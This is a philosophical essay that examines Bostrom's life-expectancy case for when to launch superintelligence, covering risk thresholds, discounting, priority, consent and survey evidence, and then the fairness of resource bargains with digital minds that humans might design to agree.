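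Suppose we have to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Let L0 be the years a person has left without superintelligence and L1 the years she has left if the launch succeeds. Launching raises her life expectancy if

(1 − x) × L1 > L0, or equivalently x < 1 − L0/L1

If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, the limit on acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom also gives a version that accounts for quality of life, in which the limit rises to 98.6 percent if each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now. The length of life after the launch matters far more. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

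The limit also depends on how long a person would live anyway.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk | Expected years if the risk is 96.5 percent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3 percent | 49 | +39 |
| 40 | 97.1 percent | 49 | +9 |
| 60 | 95.7 percent | 49 | −11 |
| 80 | 94.3 percent | 49 | −31 |

At a risk of 96.5 percent, launching is good for someone with 40 years left and bad for someone with 60. If half the population has 20 years left and the other half has 60, the average is 40, and launching raises life expectancy by 9 years on average. But the older half gains 29 years while the younger half loses 11. Ex ante Pareto requires an improvement for every person, so a calculation for the average person can't show that the principle applies.

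In this simple model the disagreement covers only a narrow range, since even a child with 80 years left gains at any risk below 94 percent. Uneven access to the new medicine would matter much more. Someone who has only a one in ten chance of getting it if the launch succeeds can expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years after a success, so she gains only if the risk is below 77 percent. Someone who knows she will never get it has no reason to accept any risk, unless the launch benefits her in some other way. She is like a named loser in the standard scheme, except that the launch may also kill everyone else.

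### Launching later

We could also launch later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Suppose the risk is 50 percent now and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year. Another year of work then lowers the risk by about 2.5 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, but this costs her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is half the time, so the cost is about 1.25 points. Waiting is better. As the risk falls, another year of work achieves less and an early death costs more. The two balance when

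risk = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 the rate after it, and r the rate at which safety improves. For a person with 40 years left, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400, and the balance is reached when the risk falls to 32 percent, after about nine years. Waiting until then gives her a life expectancy of about 774 years from today. The 97 percent limit applied only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Someone who would accept a 96 percent risk if she had no other chance should still refuse a 50 percent risk if she can wait.

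People disagree much more about when to launch than about whether to. With the same figures, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years, until the risk is 23 percent. The average person falls in between. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date. Any date that suits one group gives another group worse prospects than a different date would, so we can't use ex ante Pareto to choose between these dates.

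In his more elaborate models, safety work can speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best policy is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

### Caution, impatience and priority

These calculations treat 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Some would refuse even if heads also brought an extra year, although that toss would give someone with 40 years left an expected 40.5 years.

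He models this caution with a concave utility function, in which each additional year of life adds less utility than the one before. His central version raises the number of years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Someone with 40 years left would then take the coin toss only if heads gave her at least 102 years. If superintelligence had to be launched now or never, the highest risk of death she would accept falls from 97 percent to 93 percent.

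Impatience makes a bigger difference. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years about 18. The next table applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching, for someone with 40 years left.

| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable risk |
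|---|---|
| Years only | 97 percent |
| Concave utility | 93 percent |
| 3 percent discount rate | 44 percent |
| 3 percent discount rate, and life after launch twice as good | 72 percent |
| All three adjustments | 61 percent |

Even 44 percent is a very high risk, so the adjustments don't defeat the argument. But the limit for a person who discounts her future this way is less than half the limit in the simplest model. Bostrom is right that discounting can also favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person dislikes waiting when life afterwards is much better.

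Bostrom thinks prioritarian weighting favors an earlier launch. Old and sick people have less to lose and can't wait as long for a safer launch, so they prefer an earlier date. Giving their interests extra weight because they are badly off moves the best date for society closer to theirs. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left, although populations in poor countries are younger.

This depends on what makes a person badly off. Bostrom considers having few years left, having lived few years so far, and having a short life in total. The second measure gives extra weight to children, who have reason to prefer a later launch. He rejects it with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug. He also rejects the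 idea that a life is more or less full at seventy, which would favour a later launch too. People may value extra years less at eighty now because they expect illness and loneliness, but a successful launch would remove many of those problems. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom gives extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off before the launch. Parfit's priority view instead looks at how people end up, and it has the opposite effect, lowering the acceptable risk. If we take the square root of the years each person ends up with, the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch falls from 97 percent to 83 percent, because a failed launch leaves everybody at 0 and the weighting makes that count for more. A prioritarian who cares about both has to calculate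 the two effects together to know whether priority makes the launch date earlier or later.

### Killing 97 percent of people

In footnote 21, Bostrom says the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the human population that dies. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper objected that this undermines the argument. Suppose launching superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. By the rule, this deal is exactly as good as a 97 percent risk that everybody dies, and both are better than doing nothing. The commenter thinks most people would find the first deal morally reprehensible.

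The two deals apply the standard scheme on a vast scale, one with separate losses and the other with a common loss. The table assumes eight billion people, each with 40 years left to live.

| | 97 percent of people die | 97 percent chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years for each person | 42 | 42 |
| Deaths at the launch | 7.76 billion, for certain | 8 billion (97 percent) or none (3 percent) |
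| Fleurbaey's formula, with the square root | 1.26 | 42 |

Ex ante views treat the two deals alike if nobody knows who would be in the 97 percent, since everyone expects 42 years instead of 40 under both. Fleurbaey's formula favors the shared risk, but it gives a score of 1.26, far below the present 40, to a world in which a few people live for centuries and the rest are dead. The Principle of Full Information rules out the first deal if we would refuse to kill a known 97 percent for the sake of the others. It neither rules out nor supports the second, since an informed person would want the launch in the 3 percent of cases where it succeeds.

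But the formula doesn't explain everything that is wrong with the first deal. Hardly anybody would accept killing 80 percent of people, yet with the same square root the formula would allow it, because the other 20 percent would live for so long that the score would be 56.

Ex post contractualists have a similar difficulty. In the standard scheme a loser's complaint is clearly larger than a winner's, but here each victim loses 40 years while each survivor gains 1,360. If a complaint is only as large as what a person stands to lose or miss, the survivors have the stronger one, like the single super-beneficiary who could gain 1,000 from a ruined human's holdings. To condemn the deal, contractualists could say that the victim's complaint is stronger because she would die now, whereas a survivor would still have had 40 years without the deal. They could also say that people have a stronger claim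 not to be killed than to have their lives extended. Both answers seem reasonable, but neither follows from comparing the sizes of gains and losses.

For the shared risk, an ex post contractualist who discounts by probability compares a 97 percent chance of losing 40 years, or 38.8 expected years, with a 3 percent chance of gaining 1,360 years, or 40.8. The launch narrowly passes, and the limit is the same 97 percent as in Bostrom's rule. But discounting at this level of risk would be strange, because an ex post view is supposed to take foreseeable victims seriously, and the foreseeable result is that everybody dies.

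The commenter also argued that the shared risk is the worse deal for anybody who cares even slightly about future generations. If 3 percent of people survive, they can have children and carry on much of what we value, which is impossible if everybody dies. Details that seem to favour the shared risk can be removed, for instance by choosing the survivors at random, or by choosing whole groups of families and friends so that nobody has to outlive everyone she loves. The commenter concluded that if killing 97 percent of people is horrible, a 97 percent risk of killing everyone is horrible too.

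Bostrom answered that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching at a lower risk than that raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and the later models add some of what it leaves out. He also said there may be reasons to treat a lottery that involves actively killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes match on some measures. Some people care about how unequal the outcomes are, as well as whether everyone had the same chance.

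The second of these replies resembles Frick's decomposition test, which rejects a policy if somebody later has to kill a known person. It works against a lottery followed by executions. But the commenter imagined the launch itself killing 97 percent, which is closer to Otsuka's roulette wheel, where one act sets everything off and nobody chooses a victim. On Frick's view, the launch might pass the test in both versions.

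The reply about inequality is better. The first deal is horrible partly because some people gain centuries of life from an event that kills nearly everyone else. The second deal lacks this inequality because everybody shares the same fate. Someone could therefore object more strongly to the first deal than to the second. But they would also have to think that avoiding this inequality is worth more than humanity's whole future, which is harder to believe.

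The argument applies beyond the 97 percent case. In the timing model with a 50 percent starting risk, the average person does best if the launch comes when the risk is still 32 percent. On the footnote's reading, this is equivalent to killing about 2.6 billion people so that the others can live for centuries. The commenter who raised the footnote also suggested letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With these figures, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of about 16 percent, so a fairly small sacrifice by living people would halve the danger to everyone who might come after them.

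### Earlier generations and the person-affecting view

A critic in the same discussion said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have bet humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality, and we would probably not be here. This shows a weakness in the surgery comparison. The heart patient will die without the operation, and each of us will die without some great advance in medicine, but humanity is not in the patient's position because new people replace those who die.

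Bostrom had already said in the discussion that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth knowing because it may be part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where different ethical theories bargain with each other. In reply to the critic, he pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone alive is happy.

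That answer matters for an ex ante defence even if future people have no claims of their own, because existing people may want humanity to continue, and this can be one of their deepest commitments. The life expectancy figures leave out such wishes. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others who are alive. He thinks that concern for grandchildren, which favours a later launch, roughly cancels out concern for parents and grandparents, which favours an earlier one. But too few people want humanity to end for their wish to cancel out the wish that it survive.

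### The patient who hasn't signed

Surgeons ask for a patient's consent before they operate. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and sees a "shockingly elitist mindset" in the omission. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's calculations use people's expected well-being instead of their actual preferences. He guesses that if you asked an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, she would not answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think you had lost your mind.

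The 95 percent figure is an extreme case. In the basic timing model, the average person should launch immediately at that risk only if safety work reduces it by less than about 0.06 percent a year. But Häggström's point doesn't depend on such a high risk, because an ordinary person's refusal at 1 percent would conflict with nearly all of Bostrom's results.

Häggström calls it paternalism to argue that people who refuse are confused and would accept if they thought clearly about how long 1,400 years is. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes the kind that offers radical life extension with a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. The argument also appeals to what a rational person would accept, and Enoch doubted that this kind of hypothetical consent adds anything to the reasons themselves.

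Someone who refuses the risk might not be confused. Suppose a person with 40 years left refuses a 10 percent risk of universal death in exchange for a 90 percent chance of 1,400 years. To explain this purely by caution about her own life, we would have to lower the exponent in Bostrom's utility function from 0.74 to about 0.03. She would then also refuse a coin toss between death and a life ten billion times as long as her own. She more likely cares about something else, such as her children or the survival of humanity, or doesn't believe in the 1,400 years. Bostrom accepts that stated preferences may differ from narrow self-interest for reasons like these, and adds that people may also misunderstand their interests.

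A commenter said that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone else can still work out the tradeoffs to help him. In the same way, we can ask how different launch dates would serve various interests without settling who ought to choose the date. He thinks the decision will probably come from processes that are not morally ideal or fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people can nudge it in a better direction.

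This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it makes the calculation at most advice to the patient. A surgeon who has explained the odds still needs the patient's consent. A company that launched superintelligence and told the survivors of a partial disaster that their life expectancy had gone up would be like the organiser who could have asked the thousand people and didn't.

Häggström says he argued for informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That would give people a say, though those who voted no would still share the risk. The result would also depend on who can vote. Children have the most years to lose and the strongest reason to wait, but they can't vote in most elections, so the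 outcome would lean towards the earlier dates that suit older people.

### What surveys show about acceptable risk

Whether a majority would agree depends on how much risk people are willing to take, but recent surveys mostly measure how much risk people think there is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Voters who think extinction is likely but don't name AI as a top issue might accept the risk, but they might instead feel unable to do anything about it, or not firmly believe the answer they gave.

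Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to a Harvard talk about AI and extinction. Attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed AI largely without outside interference. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from about 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. Attendees were self-selected, and Soares, who gave the talk, argues publicly that superintelligence would kill everyone. In a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent and the average was 16 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers routinely give odds of 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher.

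All these estimates are below 97 percent, so by the simplest version of Bostrom's rule, even the Harvard audience should prefer launching superintelligence to never having it. The timing model, however, can favour waiting. If the risk starts at 70 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, someone with 40 years left to live should want to wait about fifteen years. If it starts at 10 or 20 percent, she should want to launch at once. After the Harvard event, 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone can hold this view and still accept some risk, just as a patient can agree to an operation and want the surgeon to make it safer.

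A few surveys come closer to measuring permission. In a US survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 46.2 percent disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Someone who thinks creating AI isn't wrong in itself may still refuse a 1 percent risk of extinction, so these answers are weak evidence of whether people would accept Bostrom's gamble. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) covers a topic closer to that gamble, but people can want regulation for many reasons, and the institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology.

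A survey to test Häggström's guess would have to describe the benefit as well as the danger. Researchers could ask people for the highest chance of everyone's death they would accept for a given number of extra healthy years, then ask again with 3 percent of people certain to survive. They could also offer a later launch at a lower risk, because someone who rejects a 10 percent risk today might accept a 1 percent risk in twenty years.

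## Bargains made before the digital minds exist

Nobody can ask most digital minds whether they accept a bargain that divides resources between them and humans, because those minds won't exist when humans settle the terms. By contrast, researchers could ask almost everyone endangered by Bostrom's gamble whether they accept it.

Such bargains are suspiciously easy to justify ex ante because a mind that doesn't exist yet has no expected welfare for the bargain to lower. If the 1,000 humans of the standard scheme let digital minds have 99.99 percent of a huge future economy and guarantee themselves the rest, every person then alive may have better prospects. The same is true if they agree to build digital minds that will work without pay until someone deletes them. Both bargains satisfy ex ante Pareto for the same reason, so satisfying it does little to show that the first one is fair.

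If humans later cite the bargain against a digital mind that wants their land, it can answer that it never signed. The parties to Shulman and Bostrom's compromise are in effect people with different moral views. The total utilitarians among them care about the welfare of digital minds, but no digital mind appointed them to negotiate. Humans born later didn't sign either. A woman who relies on the bargain in 2200 can say only that her ancestors acquired the property fairly and passed it on to her, which the digital mind disputes.

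A digital mind doesn't have a complaint just because it never signed the bargain. It also matters whether the bargain made the mind worse off, which is hard to judge when the bargain may have affected whether the mind exists. Philosophers have discussed the same problem about future children.

### Ann or Bob

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, who devised the case of Adam and Bill, later considered people who may never exist. *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* (2016) describes a couple who will have one child, equally likely to be a girl, Ann, or a boy, Bob. You can help them move to one of two places. Your choice affects how well the child's life goes but not which child is born.

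| Where the couple moves | If Ann is born | If Bob is born |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 60 | 60 |
| Second place | 40 | 80 |

The average is 60 either way, so a utilitarian has no preference. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think you should clearly choose the first place. Prioritarians can explain why, since raising Ann from 40 to 60 matters more than raising Bob from 60 to 80. Egalitarians have more trouble explaining this, because only one child will ever exist, so nobody will be worse off than anyone else. Otsuka devised the original version of the case to raise this difficulty.

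Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey still reject the priority view because, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue, it treats one person's possible futures like those of different people. If Ann were certain to be born and would have either 40 or slightly more than 80 in the second place, moving there would be in her interest. They want a theory that recommends the second place in that case and the first place when the person might be Bob instead.

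They therefore count two things about each person who comes to exist. One is her final welfare. The other is her expected welfare conditional on existing, which is the average over only those outcomes in which she exists. Each extra unit of this second quantity counts for less the higher it already is:

amount a person receives = final welfare + J(expected welfare conditional on existing)

Here J is a function that rises more and more slowly. If J is the square root, a child in the first place receives 60 + √60 = 67.75. In the second, Ann would receive 40 + √40 = 46.32 and Bob 80 + √80 = 88.94, for an average of 67.63, so the first place is narrowly better. If Ann were certain to be born, her conditional expected welfare would be 60 in both places and they would tie. The second would then be better if the good outcome were anything above 80.

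With the square root as J, giving Bob about 80.2 instead of 80 would reverse the verdict. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey don't specify J, and someone who feels strongly about Ann needs a more sharply curved one.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey ignore people's chances of coming into existence because someone who never exists can't be wronged. Suppose you can set the probability that Jane will exist rather than Kathy, and that Jane's welfare would be slightly above 70 and Kathy's exactly 70. They think it would be better to ensure that Jane exists. If never existing counted as a life with welfare 0, fairness would require giving each of them a roughly even chance. By the same reasoning, a developer who chooses between two digital minds may build the one that would have the better life, and owes the other nothing. Otherwise developers would owe a chance of existence to every mind they could build.

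### The doctor's patient, and who may complain

Nebel (2017) objects in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* that a good chance someone once had shouldn't make her final situation count as better. In his example, a doctor's patient may have a rare condition. If she has it and the doctor does nothing, she will have a daughter, Cat, whose welfare will be 1. If she doesn't have it, she will have a son, Dan, whose welfare will be 81. The doctor can intervene so that Cat is born in either case, but this lowers the child's welfare by one, so Cat will be at 0 if her mother has the condition and at 80 if she doesn't.

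The intervention leaves the child worse off than the child who would otherwise have been born, whether or not the mother has the condition. Yet if the condition has a probability of 55 percent and J is the square root, intervening scores 42 and doing nothing scores 41.6. Intervening scores higher because Cat would then also exist if the mother lacks the condition, which raises Cat's conditional expected welfare from 1 to 36. Nebel replies that this chance is worth nothing to Cat once her welfare is 0, just as you are no better off if someone secretly buys you lottery tickets that all lose. The hundred losers of the standard scheme could say the same to an organiser who tells them that their lost chance still counts as something they have.

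Nebel suggests thinking about complaints instead. He holds that a person has a complaint only if some alternative would have left her better off and the choice didn't maximise her expected welfare conditional on existing. Her complaint is stronger the more she lost and the worse off she is. On this view, we should choose the option with the weakest complaints, after discounting each by the chance that it will arise. In the couple's case, Ann at 40 would have a stronger complaint than Bob at 60, so the first place is better. If both futures were Ann's and the second place offered her more on average, she would have no complaint about moving there.

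Nebel then changes a case like Ann and Bob's so that anyone who exists under one option would not have existed under the other. Nobody can say that she would have been better off if we had chosen differently, so neither option gives anyone a complaint. He would therefore choose the option with more expected welfare.

Voorhoeve has since changed his mind about why the first place is better. In *Equality for Prospective People* (Voorhoeve 2021), one of two embryos, Dylan or Ed, will become a child. One treatment would give Dylan an excellent life at 90 but leave Ed at 30, while another would put whichever child is born just below 60. Voorhoeve imagines Ed protesting that the first treatment gives all the expected benefits to Dylan, when they could have been divided between the two with little loss. He now thinks equality matters between the prospects of everyone who has a chance of existing,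 given our choices, even if they will never exist together. The inequality matters less when one of the children is very unlikely to be born. He rejects Nebel's objection and argues that Nebel's own view doesn't properly distinguish choices about one person's possible futures from choices between different people.

O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off*, also defends egalitarians against Otsuka's case. According to Harvard's notice of the article (2026), he thinks egalitarians fundamentally care about arbitrary inequalities, and that these needn't be between people who exist at the same time. On the version of egalitarianism he describes, it matters that a person is worse off than someone who could have existed but never did.

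### What a digital mind could object to

Suppose one digital mind will soon exist, and it is equally likely to be a whole brain emulation or a machine-learning system, depending on which research project succeeds first. Humans must set the terms now. They could promise a life at 60 to whichever mind arrives. Or they could promise 80 to the emulation and 40 to the machine-learning system, because they feel more sympathy for a mind that resembles theirs.

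All these views support equal terms, as long as the total is about the same. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's earlier view gives extra weight to the machine-learning system's poorer prospects. On Nebel's view, the system would have the stronger complaint. Voorhoeve would now add that the world should be equally ready to welcome either party.

An egalitarian who follows O'Brien could say that the machine-learning system would be worse off than the emulation that might have arrived. But someone could almost always have built a super-beneficiary with a better life than any mind that exists, so by the same comparison every actual mind, humans included, would be worse off than one that could have existed. Voorhoeve avoids much of this problem by restricting the comparison to those who have a real chance of existing, given our choices.

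The human share raises a different problem, because it sets an existing human against a possible mind. The following figures are invented.

| What humans do | Human's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 10 | Doesn't exist |
| Build the mind and keep a guaranteed share | 12 | 100 |
| Build the mind and give it everything | 0 | 200 |

If the same mind would exist under the second and third options, it can complain that the guarantee leaves it 100 worse off. This is the largest complaint, because the human would lose 12 if the mind got everything and miss out on 2 if nobody built it. The mind's complaint is still the largest if we give priority to the worse off by comparing square roots. Its loss then counts as 4.14, the human's loss as 3.46, and her missed gain as 0.30.

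Nebel's cases all concern who will exist and how well they will live, not whether to create anyone. Extending his rule to this case implies that humans should build nothing. This is odd because the bargain would be better for the human than building nothing and would give the mind a very good life. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, calls this the problem of improvable life avoidance. Theories that forbid only harmful acts may require us not to create good lives that we could have made better. Nebel allows that some versions of his view would let a great enough good outweigh complaints, which might permit the bargain.

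The philosopher Nicholas Agar might welcome the result. As Shulman and Bostrom report, he argues that we have reason not to create beings with greater moral status or capacity for welfare than ours, because their claims would override our own.

The result changes if giving everything away would have produced a different mind. Then nobody is worse off because of the guarantee, and the bargain is the only option that leaves nobody with a complaint. This is usual among humans, since a large policy change alters who meets whom and when they conceive. But a developer could start the same program under either set of terms, so the mind could say, as few future humans can, that it would have existed anyway and had more. The developer might try to avoid this complaint by writing slightly different code for each set of terms, but it would be strange if that were enough to remove it.

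Some philosophers would say that the mind's complaint counts for less because its existence depends on our choice. *To be disadvantaged or not to be* (2024) proposes valuing a population by adding up its welfare, with priority to the worse off, and subtracting only the egalitarian complaints of people who will exist whatever we do. A human who ends up much worse off than the digital minds would have such a complaint, but a mind that exists only because of the bargain would not. Otsuka, in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, agrees with contractualists that it matters morally whether someone is worse off than she could have been, but denies that justifying a principle to each particular individual is all that matters.

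None of this protects the human share for long. Once the digital mind is running, it exists whichever option is chosen, and Shulman and Bostrom note that the complications about possible people then disappear. If officials turn the mind away from human land, they are making a new decision that leaves it at 100 instead of 200. Frick makes a similar point about seizing a loser's house, that someone has to justify each act when it happens. The terms of creation may explain why the mind had no grounds to object to being built, but they don't justify everything humans do to it afterwards.

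Humans would then need a reason that doesn't depend on the bargain, such as how badly off they would be without their share. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should give up more to reduce inequality between people who both exist than between possible people of whom only one will exist, so their view favours humans more once both parties exist. But the weights matter as much as in Hong's formula, since the square root favours the mind's claim and the logarithm favours the human's.

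### Alice and the human who will lose

Even without digital minds, it isn't always clear what "better for each human" means. Anna Mahtani, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains why in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, without knowing that both were Venus. Someone could therefore believe something about Hesperus without believing it about Phosphorus. In the same way, someone can believe something about a person under one name or description without believing it about that person under another.

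In Mahtani's example, Penelope, a doctor, has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose would give a patient a welfare of 10, half a dose 4, and no medicine 0. The receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is running late. Penelope doesn't know which of them is Alice. She can give the whole dose to Ms Smith or split it between the two.

| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
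|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the whole dose to the first arrival is better in expectation for both Alice and Belinda, but worse for Ms Jones, who is either Alice or Belinda. The same two people can go by either set of names, so ex ante Pareto gives no clear verdict until someone decides which names to use.

The standard scheme with separate losses has the same ambiguity. If we list the 1,000 humans by name, each expects 10.8. We could instead list them as the first loser, the second loser and so on to the hundredth, followed by the 900 winners. The first loser, who may be Alice, expects 0. Described this way, the scheme looks exactly like the version with named losers.

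Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle. On the subvaluationist reading, a policy is better for everyone if it is better for everyone under at least one way of describing them. On the supervaluationist reading, it has to be better for everyone under every way of describing them, provided the decision-maker knows that each description picks out exactly one person and that the descriptions together cover everybody.

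The subvaluationist reading is far too permissive. Suppose a published list names the hundred losers. Number the 1,000 humans in a circle, and let k be a number from 000 to 999 that nobody has looked at yet. Each person can then be described as "the human k places after number 1", "the human k places after number 2", and so on. Each description is equally likely to fit any of the 1,000, so each has an expected value of 10.8, and the scheme counts as better for everyone even though the losers have already been named. Mahtani shows that in nearly all realistic cases this reading approves whatever raises total expected welfare. That makes it a form of utilitarianism, reached by describing people in an odd way rather than through Harsanyi's imagined choice.

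Mahtani prefers the supervaluationist reading. One objection is that descriptions like "the human k places after number 1" are contrived, and that we owe concern to Alice rather than to whoever fits them. Mahtani replies that a contrived description can still refer to a real person. We could give her an ordinary name, and someone who knew the missing facts could show us her photograph and tell us about her life, until we knew more about her than about Alice. "The first loser" isn't even a contrived description, since the organiser will have to face her.

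Steuwer's view suggests a better objection. He argued that before a truly random draw, a phrase such as "the person whom the ball will hit" doesn't yet pick anyone out. Mahtani relies on any kind of uncertainty the decision-maker has, including uncertainty about the next roll of a die. The two would agree about a list locked in a safe, where somebody is already the first loser, but they could disagree about a draw that hasn't happened.

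The readings give the same result for a common loss, because all the humans share one fate and each expects 10.8 however we describe them. Ex ante Pareto therefore seems to hold in such cases, where Fleurbaey also wanted to keep it.

But adding a single digital mind changes this. Suppose its welfare stays at 10 whatever happens to the humans. The worse off of Alice and the digital mind is then the digital mind, at 10, if the humans win, and Alice, at 0, if they lose. The expected welfare of whichever is worse off is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 under the scheme and 10 without it. On the supervaluationist reading, the common loss is no longer better for everyone, although it leaves the digital mind's welfare unchanged and raises the expected welfare of every named human.

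Mahtani assumes a fixed population, so minds whose existence depends on the bargain aren't covered. Before any digital mind exists, the organiser can therefore call the common loss better for everyone, but not once one exists or is certain to exist. Because the argument depends so heavily on timing, humans have a motive to hurry, and the minds that arrive later have a reason to distrust it.

### Building minds that agree

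Humans could try to get the missing consent by designing digital minds that would gladly agree to the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom think the human share would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it and wanted it to continue. They also ask whether it would be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent.

They compare this with raising children. Every culture tries to pass on its norms, including respect for parents, through education, conversation and scolding. Genetically altering eggs and sperm to produce particular attitudes would be more controversial. Even if the procedure were safe and available to everyone, and no foolish parent or oppressive government misused it, some people would still object to controlling a child's inclinations in such detail. A child can think about what she is taught and argue back, whereas genetic engineering would fix her attitudes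 before she had a mind.

Shulman and Bostrom see two ways digital minds may differ from engineered children. First, a machine may have no natural default that its makers can leave alone, as parents can with a child. Its programmers have to choose some objective and training, so perhaps they may as well choose what has the best consequences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the one her parents added. She might sacrifice too much out of guilt about disappointing them, or feel thwarted without knowing why. A digital mind might avoid this if its designers could make it more unified, or give it a light concern for humans that didn't interfere with its other aims. Shulman and Bostrom say they can't fully evaluate the objections.

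Their first point shows that designers have to choose something, but not that they may choose whatever suits them. Parents also have to pick a school for their child, but it would be wrong to pick one that trained her to give them her wages for life. The second point is stronger, because a mind with no inner conflict would suffer less under the arrangement. But it depends on engineering that may not work, and a hidden conflict might be hard to detect in a mind trained to say it was content.

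A mind built to agree actually consents, unlike someone whose consent is only hypothetical. On Enoch's account, the arrangement may also avoid alienating the mind, because the terms fit its deepest commitments. But its agreement does much less to respect its sovereignty, because the designers settled the answer before the mind existed.

Engineered agreement is in one way worth less than hypothetical consent. The doctor in Enoch's example has to consider what the unconscious Christian Scientist would have said, and the patient might have refused. A designer who controls whether a digital mind agrees can make it accept any terms, including unpaid work and early deletion, so its agreement is no evidence that the terms are fair. Agreement from a million copies of that mind would add no evidence.

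We can also reverse the roles in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with non-digital minds. Suppose digital minds someday manage human reproduction and assemble each embryo's genes from scratch, so that there is no natural default to respect. They choose genes that make the next generation happy to give up the human share. Few people would think those children's agreement made the transfer fair. If it doesn't, the agreement of digital minds that humans designed to protect the human share can't do much to justify that share either.

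Humans could use hypothetical consent more honestly by asking whether digital minds with many different aims, none chosen to favour humans, would accept the terms if they understood them. If most would, the terms are probably reasonable, and designing minds to accept them serves mainly to prevent conflict. Agreement is weak evidence that the terms are reasonable if it comes only from minds designed to accept them.

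Designers could also give digital minds a mild concern for humans, tell them where it came from, and leave them able to change both the concern and the terms of the bargain. If the minds then left the human share in place, the decision would be at least partly theirs, but humans would have to accept that the minds might decide otherwise.
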